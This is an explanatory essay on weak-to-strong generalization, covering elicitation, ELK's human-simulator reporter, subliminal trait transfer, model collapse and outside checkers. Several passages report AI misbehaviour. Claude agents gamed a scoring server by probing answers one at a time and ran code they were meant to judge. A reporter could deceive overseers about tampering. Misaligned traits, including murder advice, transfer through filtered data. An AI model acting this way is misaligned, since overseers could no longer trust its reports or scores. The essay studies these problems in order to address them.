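| Task | What the student predicts | PGR with plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | a yes-or-no answer, for example about grammar, sentiment or ethics | over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | the best first move | near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the two models were close in size |
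| Reward modelling | which of two ChatGPT responses people preferred | about 10%, almost never over 20% |

The student beat its supervisor in nearly every pairing. Larger students recovered a larger share of the performance gap on the language tasks but a smaller share on chess puzzles.

Every student was pretrained, and much of the gain on language tasks could be elicitation. On seven of these tasks, Burns and colleagues put five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning. For the largest models, this often worked about as well as fine-tuning on a full set of correct labels. Five yes-or-no labels carry at most 5 bits, so the models must have got nearly everything else from pretraining, the questions and the wording of the prompt.

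Burns and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict an answer from a network's internal activations. A probe trained on correct labels was right 72% of the time on the original model and 78% after the model was fine-tuned on weak labels. Full fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82%. The weak labels therefore made the correct answer easier for a linear classifier to extract, which is a gain in usable information, though it may have required very little new information about the target.

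Reward modelling gave the worst results, although it matters most for the original motivation because developers use reward models to train assistants. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model may not represent this comparison prominently. To test this, they first trained the student to predict the text of ChatGPT conversations, without ratings, and then fine-tuned it on weak labels. PGR rose by roughly 10–20%, even though they gave the ceiling model the same extra training. The unlabelled inputs, U, were the additional source of information here.

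The poor results may also have arisen because human ratings depend partly on the particular raters and their instructions. Pretraining may provide little information about either, just as it provided none about the imagined reader who preferred poems that mention the sun. Only labels can supply this information, and a weak supervisor's labels contain only part of it.

### Giving the student's own knowledge more weight

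Burns and colleagues improved the language results by adding a confidence term to the training loss. In simplified form, the student trains towards

(1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1.

Suppose the weak label gives "positive" a probability of 0.3 and the student currently gives it 0.8. With α = 0.5 and the student's prediction rounded to 1, the training target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. This is above 0.5, so the student can keep its answer instead of switching to the supervisor's.

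With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence term raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly hurt smaller students and did not help on every dataset. The term gives the student's prior knowledge more influence and the labels less, but adds no information about the target. It therefore also preserves any mistake the student makes confidently. On these tasks the term usually helped, because the student mainly stopped copying the supervisor's errors. In a few cases the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it had trained on.

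For chess, a sequence of models worked better. The smallest model labelled examples for a slightly larger one, which labelled examples for the next, through two intermediate sizes to the final student. Each model also had its own pretraining, so the final student could draw on the prior knowledge of several models. If the labels had been each model's only source of information, the extra steps could only have lost information. Accuracy kept rising with the size of the student, whereas it had levelled off under direct supervision. The same procedure helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

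### An automated search for better methods

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat (about half a billion parameters) and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base (about four billion). The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The Claude agents then proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. Their best method reached 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours of work, costing about $18,000.

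Most of the methods that Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe rely heavily on the student's prior knowledge. One that reached 0.93 begins by searching the student's internal activations for a direction that gives opposite answers when the two responses swap places. This direction divides the examples into two groups but does not show which group contains the examples where A is better. The method picks the interpretation that agrees with most of the weak labels, which requires at most one bit of information from them. It also uses the labels to weight examples and in a first round of training, so they contribute more information in total.

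Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, treats the weak label as noisy evidence and combines it with the student's own opinion using Bayes' rule. Suppose the student gives "A is better" a probability of 0.8, but the supervisor chooses B. If the method estimates that the supervisor is wrong on 30% of such examples, the updated probability of A is

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63,

and the training label favours A. With an estimated error rate of 10%, the probability falls to 0.31 and the supervisor prevails. The method then trains the student on the updated labels, re-estimates the supervisor's error rates, and repeats.

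Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) tested two of the best methods on tasks the agents had not worked on. The top method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its supervisor on code. This method depended on the student's unaided predictions, which were much weaker for code.

The method based on Bayes' rule also produced no clear gain on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. Accuracy rose by half a percentage point, which was within the noise. According to Wen, Qiu and colleagues, the pretrained model's own preferences between the responses were too weak to correct many labels. This fits the formula, because Bayes' rule returns the supervisor's probability unchanged when the student's is 0.5. The researchers had asked the model only to choose A or B, and they suspect that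 letting it reason first would have elicited more of its knowledge.

The agents could not see the correct test labels, but they could also learn about the target by submitting predictions as often as they liked and receiving a PGR score. Some changed a single answer and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Others ran the code they were supposed to judge. Anthropic disqualified the entries where it caught either practice. Even honest use of the scores reveals some information, since choosing the best of 1,000 fixed methods can provide up to 10 bits about the test labels. The score of 0.97 may therefore be somewhat too high, and the results on new tasks are better evidence that a method works.

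### Whether pretraining had already covered the tasks

Burns and colleagues warn that what they call pretraining leakage may affect their results. A large language model has probably read simple science questions like the ones in their tests, along with the answers. A future model might instead learn superhuman abilities through trial and error, with no examples of them in its pretraining text. Those abilities could be harder to elicit, in which case the results are too optimistic.

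Burns and colleagues repeated the experiment with images. The student used features from DINO, which is trained on images without labels. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older and less accurate image classifier. A linear probe trained on these features with AlexNet's labels recovered about 40–60% of the gap, although no labels could have leaked into DINO's pretraining.

This rules out memorized answers but not a milder form of the objection, that the student may already have a good representation of the task without having seen the test questions. A network can learn to group pictures of dogs together without seeing the word "dog", and the weak labels are then needed only to name the group. The same limitation applies to the datasets of Wen, Qiu and colleagues, which they designed so that a model could not solve them by remembering its pretraining data.

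The pattern of successes and failures supports the milder objection. Weak supervision worked well on familiar language tasks and poorly on reward modelling, and the automated methods struggled where the student's own predictions were weak. The inequality does not help decide the matter, because I(T;P) does not distinguish a memorized answer from a general ability. That difference is important to a developer who wants to predict how a future model will behave.

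### Students with no pretraining

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) ruled out prior knowledge in the students by training them from scratch to match a teacher language model's next-word probabilities. The models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, and some students were larger than their teachers. The students trained on ordinary web text, but the training loss compared their predictions only with the teacher's, not with the actual next word.

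Some of the larger students predicted real text better than their teachers did, but only when training data was limited. As the amount of data grew towards 512 billion tokens, the students' loss on real text rose again until it matched their teachers'. Busbridge and colleagues attribute this match to imitation by students large enough to represent their teachers.

They do not explain why the student does better in the meantime. Their formula for predicting a student's loss cannot describe this period either, because it always adds a positive amount to the teacher's loss. Elicitation cannot explain the result, since these students had no earlier abilities to bring out. The student may have filtered out some of the teacher's errors, which it can do without additional information, as in the theorems on limited labels. It may also have learned from the web text itself, which shows what sequences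 of words people write.

Burns and colleagues saw a similar decline with pretrained students. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on reward modelling often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Using correct labels to choose the best stopping point would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 on language tasks.

### Weak models as critics

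A weak model may be able to point out a problem in an answer even if it can't solve the task itself. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a strong model answer a question, a weak model criticize the answer, and the strong model revise it. With Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) as the strong model and a 3.8-billion-parameter version as the critic, accuracy at following detailed instructions rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. Accuracy on difficult science questions rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%.

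To test whether the content of the criticism mattered, Jin and colleagues also reused critiques that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one, where they could find any. The table gives the percentage of questions on which at least one of 16 attempts was right.

| | Following instructions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 77.8 | 83.8 |
| Revision after a weak critique | 90.8 | 90.4 |
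| Revision after a harmful critique | 88.0 | 83.3 |

Harmful critiques removed the whole gain on the science questions but only a small part of the gain on instruction following, which suggests that the strong model benefited largely from having another try at the instruction-following tasks. No comparison included revision without a critique, so the critic's contribution to instruction following is unclear.

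These experiments change no weights, so any improvement comes from the strong model's existing abilities and what the critic knows. A good critique can narrow down where the error is, but the strong model still has to correct it. The critic can be much weaker than the model it criticizes. On 60 competition mathematics problems, a critic that solved 40% of them by itself helped a stronger model go from 43 correct answers to 45, though a difference of two problems could be chance.

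Jin and colleagues then trained strong models to answer as if they had already received the critique. For each training question, the model used a critique to revise its answer, and the researchers kept the critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. The model with the critique then taught the same model without it.

Accuracy peaked during training at 68.7% on instructions, up from 61.6%, and at 42.7% on a set of science questions, up from 38.2%. By the end of training, the science score had fallen to 39.3%. The filter also gave the student information that the weak critic did not have, because filtering requires knowing which revised answers are correct.

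### A weak teacher combined with an answer checker

In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) compared learning from a weak teacher with and without an outside check. The student, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, wrote its own solutions to problems. In plain distillation, it learned to match the probabilities that a 4-billion-parameter teacher gave to each next token. Its accuracy rose quickly, then levelled off near the teacher's, much as the scaling experiments would suggest.

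Their alternative uses an automatic checker to decide what the student should learn, and the teacher to speed up the learning:

1. The checker marks the student's solutions right or wrong, which determines a direction g in which to adjust the student's token scores.
2. Comparing the teacher before and after its own training on the task gives a direction d, which shows how that training changed the teacher's preferences.
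3. The method multiplies the part of g that lies along d by 1.5 and leaves the rest unchanged.

If g is (2, 3) and d is horizontal, the adjustment becomes (3, 3). If g is (−2, 3), the checker conflicts with the teacher's direction, and the adjustment eventually becomes (−3, 3) because the method phases this case in gradually. If g is zero, the adjustment is zero, and the teacher cannot move the student.

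| Average accuracy (%) | Competition mathematics | Logic and number puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 38.7 | 44.7 |
| Student before training | 26.0 | 5.0 |
| Plain distillation | 39.4 | 42.8 |
| Checker alone | 39.4 | 41.8 |
| Checker and teacher's direction | 51.9 | 55.2 |

The figures for trained students are averages over five points during training, so they depend on how fast a student learns as well as on its final result. In one experiment, a teacher that solved 29% of a set of logic puzzles helped a student reach about 88%.

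The checker is a separate source of information about the correct answers, so the teacher's knowledge does not limit the student's. The gain could still be partly elicitation, because a checker can only reward solutions that the student already sometimes produces. Park and colleagues found that when all of a student's attempts at a problem received the same mark, the method had nothing to amplify and the teacher did not help.

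### Choosing supervisors by what the student inherits

Li and Cai argued in November 2026 that the most accurate of several weak supervisors can be the wrong one to choose, because a student inherits only the errors that it can represent. In the earlier example, the student's answers can move only along a horizontal axis, and the target is on that axis. Suppose supervisor A's answer is off by (1, 3) and supervisor B's by (2, 0). Their squared errors are 10 and 4, so B is more accurate. But training removes the vertical part of each error, so a student trained on A has a squared error of 1, while a student trained on B has a squared error of 4.

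Li and Cai prove that when several supervisors are combined, the weights that make the combined labels most accurate can be far from the best weights for the student. In a simulation, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they had more structure. Filtering of this kind needs no information beyond the labels. It is not elicitation, because the student doesn't need to know anything about the particular target.

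Choosing the right supervisor does require more information. Li and Cai construct two possible targets and two supervisors, each of which would make the same predictions whichever target was correct. If the first target is correct, the best mixture gives the first supervisor a weight of 5/8, and the student's error is 2. If the second is correct, that mixture gives an error of 3, and the two weights should be swapped. A developer without correct labels cannot tell which target is correct, however much unlabelled data they have. The best they can do in the worst case is weight the supervisors equally, which gives an error of 2.25.

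A few correct labels are enough to settle such choices. With m supervisors, at most m − 1 numbers are missing, however large the student is. In the simulations, estimating d missing numbers from n correct labels added an error of roughly d/n times the variance of the noise in those labels. With five supervisors, 400 correct labels and a noise variance of 1, this is about 0.01. These results assume squared error and a student that learns linearly. Li and Cai leave open how often accuracy is such a poor guide among real language models.

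## Telling the intended task from the supervisor's errors

A strong student may be able to predict both the true answer to a question and the answer its supervisor would give. Two hypotheses can then account for the weak labels. Under the truth hypothesis, the task is to give the true answer. Under the imitation hypothesis, the task is to give the supervisor's answer, right or wrong. If the supervisor labelled every training example correctly, both hypotheses predict the same labels, and Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged:

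posterior odds = prior odds × P(labels | truth) / P(labels | imitation) = prior odds × 1.

However many labels there are, they carry zero bits about which hypothesis the developer intends. Only the student's prior determines how it answers questions that the supervisor would get wrong.

### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, in which an AI system guards a diamond. A network called the predictor takes a sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. The system then chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera and still produce a video that looks good. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent what really happened. The developers therefore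 train an extra part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal state.

People can only label answers reliably in situations they understand. Two very different reporters do equally well on those:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports it.
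- The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video. It works out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that.

The two reporters give different answers once the system tampers with the camera in a way that no person could detect. The translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the simulator answers that it is safe. Asking the supervisor about such cases does not help, because the simulator predicts exactly what the supervisor will answer. Evidence for the translator has to come from elsewhere, such as a person who opens the vault and tests the diamond.

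A preference for simple programs may favour the simulator. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. They imagine people who see only how many cells are alive in each large block and think in terms of objects that stay still, flicker or move. A translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. A simulator needs only people's rules for how the objects behave, and the length of those rules grows more slowly. For large enough objects, the simulator is shorter, and it may also be faster.

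Developers can add terms to the training loss that penalize signs of simulation. Suppose certain actions lead to camera tampering 49% of the time and protect the diamond 1% of the time, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People do not know that these actions cause tampering, so whenever the diamond looks safe, they consider tampering and real safety equally likely. The simulator therefore gives each an overall probability of about 25% but almost never reports both together, although independent events with those probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time. Penalizing this odd negative correlation would favour the translator. But a reporter could also avoid the penalty by simulating people and then adjusting its answers to hide the correlation.

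The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a similar failure in a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are more sensitive to the predictor's internal state. A human simulator can earn this reward by using the state as a random seed to choose among the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers then vary with the state without revealing what the state means.

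### How errors favour imitation

Mistakes in the labels break the tie in favour of imitation. Suppose the supervisor answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets five wrong. Under the truth hypothesis, the student has to treat the mistakes as noise. If it expects a random 5% of labels to be wrong, the probability it gives to the whole set is

0.95⁹⁵ × 0.05⁵ ≈ 2^−28.6.

A student that can predict exactly which questions the supervisor gets wrong gives the same labels a probability of 1 under the imitation hypothesis. The labels then favour imitation over truth by 28.6 bits, so truth remains more probable only if the prior favoured it by more than about 420 million to one.

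A prior based on program length can easily produce such odds, because each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's probability. If the supervisor's mistakes take an extra 10,000 bits to describe, the prior favors the true task over imitation of the supervisor by 10,000 bits. At a 5% error rate, each label reduces that advantage by an average of 0.286 bits, so it is gone after about 35,000 labels. More data from the same supervisor can therefore make the student worse. This fits the finding of Busbridge and colleagues that students come to match their teachers when data are plentiful. Gradient descent is not exact Bayesian inference, so the formula cannot predict when this will happen in a real network.

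The gain from imitation also depends on how predictable the supervisor's mistakes are. The gain per label is the mutual information between the question and whether the supervisor gets it wrong. If the supervisor errs at random, no student can predict the errors, and the gain is zero. If all the mistakes fall within a recognizable tenth of the questions, where the supervisor is wrong half the time, the gain is 0.286 − 0.1 = 0.186 bits per label.

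Christiano and colleagues estimate how few mistakes a developer can afford. If 10,000 examples are enough to train the direct translator, the error rate has to be well below 1 in 10,000. Even a single predictable mistake among 10,000 labels gives imitation 14.7 bits, or odds of about 27,000 to one. They suggest several remedies:

- penalize an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better;
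- train an AI critic to point out how a person's judgement might be wrong, and leave the doubtful cases unlabelled;
- search for the few examples that most affect the reporter's answers to disputed questions, then relabel or discard them.

They think data errors are easier to handle than choosing between two reporters that fit perfect data equally well. Even if every error were removed, the data could not be used to choose between them.

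### Whether a strong student must imitate

Abram Demski, who wrote the LessWrong post that compares the student to the reader of a misprinted textbook, argued in November 2025 that imitation takes more ability than it seems to. Demski's example is a weak model that gives equal weight to two hypotheses, "always heads" and "always tails", and picks one at random for each label, so its labels look like tosses of a fair coin. A student that had both hypotheses and many others, but not the hypothesis of a fair coin, could not imitate the weak model. Demski compares this to emulating an old games console, which takes a much more powerful computer than the console itself.

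A commenter objected that this weak model would produce all heads or all tails, never a mixture. Demski conceded that the example was confusing and gave another, in which 90% of a teacher's sampled answers are aligned with what the developer wants and 10% are misaligned. A student that can represent "aligned" and "misaligned" but not a 90–10 mixture will settle on "aligned", which fits best. This works only if the student's hypotheses allow for errors. Otherwise, the student would reject "aligned" at the first misaligned answer. Demski added that the model probably understates the role of gradient descent.

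Demski still expects the student to imitate the supervisor, errors included, once the gap between the models is large enough and the student sees enough labels. This may happen sooner if the student's pretraining text includes the supervisor's output, because the student then already knows how to imitate it. Within the range Burns and colleagues tested, however, larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller ones did. Possibly, better pretraining strengthened the students' prior for the true answers and there were too few labels to overcome it.

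Demski proposes limiting how much the student can learn from the weak model. An ordinary Bayesian update treats each label as a fact. A softer update, which Demski calls virtual evidence, might only double the odds that the label is correct, raising a probability of 2/3 to 4/5. On their own, softer updates only delay the student's imitation of the weak model, so Demski also proposes capping the weak model's total influence.

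In the 5% example, suppose the student's prior favours truth over imitation by 50 bits. Without a cap on the labels' total weight, imitation overtakes truth after about 175 labels. If the total is capped at the weight of 100 ordinary labels, imitation gains at most 28.6 bits and truth stays ahead. That is still enough weight to identify the task, because an unrelated rule that disagrees with half of the 100 labels falls about 191 bits behind truth. Setting the cap is difficult because the developer doesn't know the student's prior.

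Demski is no more hopeful than before that weak labels can produce superhuman performance. If the student mainly draws on its pretraining, its performance is limited to roughly "the best of what is present in the pretraining data", which in many domains means the best human performance. The network's built-in tendencies might take it past that limit, but Demski points out that they are not humanlike.

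### Human feedback as a channel

When the target is what people want, the weak supervisor is a person who may not fully understand or express it. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, models this as a chain with two steps:

values U → judgements H → feedback Y.

Each step takes place in a known context S, such as the question and the responses under comparison. A person first forms a judgement from their values and then expresses it, perhaps as a rating. Both steps have a limited capacity, which is the most information they can pass on. The data processing inequality gives

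I(U;Y | S) ≤ min{I(U;H | S), I(H;Y | S)} ≤ C,

where C is the smaller of the two capacities, averaged over contexts. A better rating form therefore does not help if the person's judgement is the bottleneck.

Cao then uses Fano's inequality to turn missing information into a minimum error. Suppose there are M equally likely things that a person might want, each with its own suitable action, and that any unsuitable action costs at least d. With C in bits,

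average loss ≥ d × (1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M).

For 1,024 possibilities, a capacity of 3 bits and a loss of 1 for every unsuitable action, the minimum average loss is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. Doubling the capacity to 6 bits lowers the minimum to 0.3. With about a million possibilities (20 bits) and a capacity of 3 bits, the minimum is 0.8. An average loss of 0.1 would require at least 8 bits for 1,024 possibilities and 17 bits for a million.

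The formula does not contain the number of labels, and Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot get past the minimum. This follows from Cao's assumptions that the learner chooses each action after seeing one piece of feedback and that every example has a new, independent target. If one person's values stay the same across many examples, the feedback can add up. Three messages of 3 bits each could carry 9 of the 10 bits, which would make the formula's minimum zero. More feedback is useless only if every message comes from the same mistaken judgement, because H then limits what they can carry in total.

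Cao also divides the information that a trained model contains about its feedback data D:

I(D;model) = I(U;model) + I(D;model | U).

The first term is information about people's values, and the second is everything else in the feedback, including predictable mistakes. Limited capacity restricts only the first term, so further training may mostly increase the second. Cao suggests this helps explain sycophancy, in which a model tells people what they want to hear, and reward hacking, in which it scores well without doing what they wanted. The human simulator is an extreme case. The paper does not measure the capacity of real human feedback, so it can't show how much of either problem this mechanism causes.

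The minimum also assumes that people's values reach the model only through the context and the feedback. A pretrained model has already been trained on a lot of text about what people want, which may leave so few bits missing that even low-capacity feedback can supply them. Burns and colleagues similarly argue that a model that can write complicated programs should also be able to judge whether a program does what the user asked. *A Statistical Framework for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves that weak feedback can succeed by eliciting knowledge the model already has.

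Pretraining weakens Cao's conclusion but doesn't remove the problem of imitation, because the pretraining text also describes human misconceptions and biases. A model that has learned both what people want and how they misjudge it may need only one more bit to determine which of the two it reports. Feedback from those same people can't teach it to report the truth.

### Labels that carry unrelated traits

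A student can also pick up traits of its supervisor that are unrelated to the task. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They told the model GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed everything except correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned another copy of the model on 10,000 of these examples. That copy answered "owl" to over 60% of questions about its favourite animal, up from 12% before the fine-tuning. Numbers from a model without the owl instruction had no comparable effect.

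Harmful traits spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, a kind of training known to make models behave badly in general, then had it solve school mathematics problems. They kept only solutions with correct answers and no visible sign of bad behaviour. A student trained on these solutions gave misaligned responses, some recommending murder, to about 8% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. So keeping only examples with correct answers does not guarantee that a student learns only the intended task.

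The effect depends on the two models starting from the same weights or from models that behave almost identically. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point, passed traits to each other, but GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions did not. Students also failed to pick up the preference when the numbers appeared in their prompt instead of their training data. This kind of transfer is probably limited in most weak-to-strong experiments, because the supervisor and the student differ in size.

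A theorem by Cloud and colleagues explains why the starting weights matter. For squared error, the argument takes three steps:

1. The teacher starts from the shared weights and changes them by a small amount Δ. Its outputs on any set of inputs change by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how outputs respond to the weights.
2. A student that starts from the same weights and trains to match those outputs changes its weights in the direction JᵀJΔ.
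3. The inner product of this direction with Δ is |JΔ|², which is never negative.

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction on any inputs, unless the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs for those inputs. The argument fails for a student with different starting weights, because its J is different. The shared weights are side information that makes the numbers easier to decode. The data processing inequality still holds, because the student learns the trait from data that depend on it, even though a person reading the numbers would notice nothing.

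The theorem guarantees the direction of the effect but not that it is large. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact (2026)* claims that the effect depends on LoRA, a method of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. It also notes that the results on GPT models are hard to interpret because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. In the open models that Cloud and colleagues tested, some animal preferences did not transfer.

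In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied why the effect usually takes tens of thousands of examples. They gave the teacher its trait by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, then trained the student to find that vector from the teacher's number sequences. The student recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred sequences when trained on soft labels, the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. It did much worse with hard labels, the tokens the teacher actually wrote, even with tens of thousands of sequences.

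A few hundred sequences therefore contain enough information about the trait, and noise in the hard labels is what makes it difficult to extract. Some directions of the vector strongly affect which numbers the teacher writes, and the student learns these quickly. Other directions have little effect and take many more training steps. In the simplified model of Chen and colleagues, after k steps the student has learned a share

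1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

of each direction, where r is its learning speed. After ten steps this is 65% for r = 0.1 but only 1% for r = 0.001, which takes 1,000 steps to reach 63%. By then the student has also fitted the noise in the hard labels, which is largest relative to the signal in the slow directions. With 500 sequences, the student's error was lowest after 100 steps and then rose. With 8,000 sequences it kept falling until step 880. Sampling new answers to the same 500 prompts helped as much as adding new prompts, as one would expect if noise is the obstacle.

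Chen and colleagues tested only traits that a single vector can represent, in two models, so other traits may behave differently. Their result still agrees with the data processing inequality, because the teacher draws each hard label at random from the soft one, and the hard label therefore cannot carry more information about the teacher. A developer who uses soft labels to convey more about the target may also convey more about the supervisor, at least when the two models share their starting weights.

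## Training on a model's own outputs, and the role of outside checks

A model can also act as its own supervisor. It produces a set of answers, a developer trains it on them, and the new version produces the next set. Let Zₜ be the model after t rounds and Dₜ the data it then produces. If no other information about the target T enters the loop, each round forms a Markov chain,

T → Zₜ → Dₜ → Zₜ₊₁,

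and the data processing inequality gives

I(T;Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(T;Zₜ).

The bound also holds if training continues from the weights of Zₜ, because the new model still depends on T only through Zₜ. If every round instead restarts from the original model Z₀, a later round can regain information about T that an earlier round lost, but that information can never exceed I(T;Z₀).

Li and colleagues derive this bound and call collapse a predicted outcome of such a loop. The inequality alone does not imply collapse, because it allows equality, and a model that reproduced its own behaviour perfectly would stay the same. The decline comes from sampling and fitting errors, which Li and colleagues also give as the reason real loops usually lose information.

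### How models collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trace model collapse to errors from finite samples, models that may be too simple for the data, and imperfect training. Finite sampling alone is enough to cause collapse. Suppose a model learns only how often each word occurs, and each generation trains on 1,000 words from the one before. A word with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance of being absent from the next sample. The next model then gives it a probability of zero, so the word can't appear in any later generation.

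When each model is trained only on the previous model's outputs, words keep disappearing until only one is left. Shumailov and colleagues show that each word's chance of being the last one left equals its original frequency. The last model therefore has exactly as much information about the original frequencies as a single word drawn from real text.

"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" (Shumailov et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which each generation of a 125-million-parameter language model trained on text generated by the previous one. Later generations got worse at predicting real text when they saw none of the original data, but only slightly worse when each generation also trained on a random 10% of it.

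In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of using model-generated data in each round of training: replacing the old data or adding to them. When they pretrained small language models on children's stories, replacement made the models steadily worse, whereas accumulation left them as good as before or slightly better. Dohmatob and colleagues had already proved that, for a linear model, the error under replacement grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that it stays bounded under accumulation. Round i adds an error proportional to 1/i², because its data are a shrinking share of the total, so the sum of these errors never exceeds π²/6 ≈ 1.64 times the first.

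Keeping the original data lets later models relearn what earlier ones lost, but it cannot take them beyond the information in those data. Fresh real data can. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied a model that estimates a normal distribution from an accumulating mixture of real and generated data, without knowing which is which. They prove that its estimates converge to the truth if and only if

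Σ (real share of each new batch) × (that batch's share of all data so far) = ∞.

The second factor is roughly 1/t when all batches are the same size. If 1% of every batch is real data, the sum is about 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, so the model recovers. If the real share falls as 1/√t, the sum is finite, so some error remains permanently.

Recovery can be extremely slow. When 90% of each batch is generated, the squared error of the estimated mean after t rounds shrinks roughly as t^(−0.2), so reducing it tenfold takes 100,000 times as many rounds, compared with ten times as many when most of the data is real. This may be why *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that small fixed shares of real data are not enough in practice, although the studies behind that statement also use other models and training schemes.

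Most of these experiments used small models. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, used models with 7 and 13 billion parameters from OLMo-2, a family of open models. In each of three rounds, the model generated a billion tokens of text and then continued pretraining on them. The average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to 58.6 for the smaller model and from 65.3 to 63.6 for the larger one. Selecting generated text by its predictability under the model did not help. Training on a billion tokens of real text improved the smaller model and left the larger one's average score roughly unchanged, so the training procedure itself did not cause the declines.

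### Adding an outside signal

Let S be an external signal, such as the result of running a program that the model wrote. The new model now depends on both Zₜ and S, so the bound becomes

I(T;Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(T;Zₜ,S) = I(T;Zₜ) + I(T;S | Zₜ).

Li and colleagues propose this criterion. The ceiling rises by the amount of information the signal provides about the target beyond what the model already contains. A coin toss does not depend on the model either, but it adds nothing because it is unrelated to the target.

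A developer can use a checker's verdicts to filter training data. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts. The developer samples ten solutions, the checker passes two, and the developer fine-tunes the model on those two. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also uses the failures. It gives each solution a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, then subtracts the average reward of 0.2. Training makes a correct solution more probable, with a weight of +0.8, and a wrong one less probable, with a weight of −0.2. In both methods the model generates the solutions itself, so only the checker's verdicts can add information about the target.

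A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit. If a fraction p of attempts pass, the average is at most h(p), the entropy of a coin with that bias:

| Share of attempts that pass | Most information per verdict |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits |

At a 1% pass rate, a pass provides 6.6 bits of information but is rare, while a failure provides 0.014 bits because the model was almost certain to fail. Identifying one of 1,024 equally likely rules would take at least 10 pass-or-fail verdicts at a 50% pass rate and at least 124 at 1%.

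As in the experiments with 13 trained parameters, these few bits can still be more useful than a full written solution. If a problem has 1,024 acceptable solutions, training the model to reproduce one of them also makes it learn up to 10 irrelevant bits about which one was chosen.

Li and colleagues stress that the signal must stay stable while the model changes. In one of their experiments, a judge model had to infer what users wanted and then assess whether responses complied. They trained it repeatedly on its own judgements. The responses stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer of them each round until it rejected nearly all. Random noise did much less damage. Another judge scored each response 16 times and gave the same verdict every time on only 24% of them, yet models trained on its scores improved and generalized well.

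An outside signal can also teach the wrong thing. Li and colleagues trained a judge of mathematical solutions on correct examples from one family of models and wrong examples from another. The first family wrote longer answers, and the judge learned to recognize length and style instead of correctness. Its training reward kept rising while its accuracy on balanced examples stalled. The labels did carry information about correctness, but they also fitted a pattern that was easier to learn.

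### Checkers that could not solve the problem

A checker can be far less capable than the student because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Someone who doesn't know how to factor 8,633 can still multiply 89 by 97 and confirm that the product is 8,633. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of integration. Finding a formula for an integral can be difficult, but a computer can test a proposed formula by evaluating it at a few points. Such a checker needs less ability than the weak critics in earlier experiments, which had to explain what was wrong.

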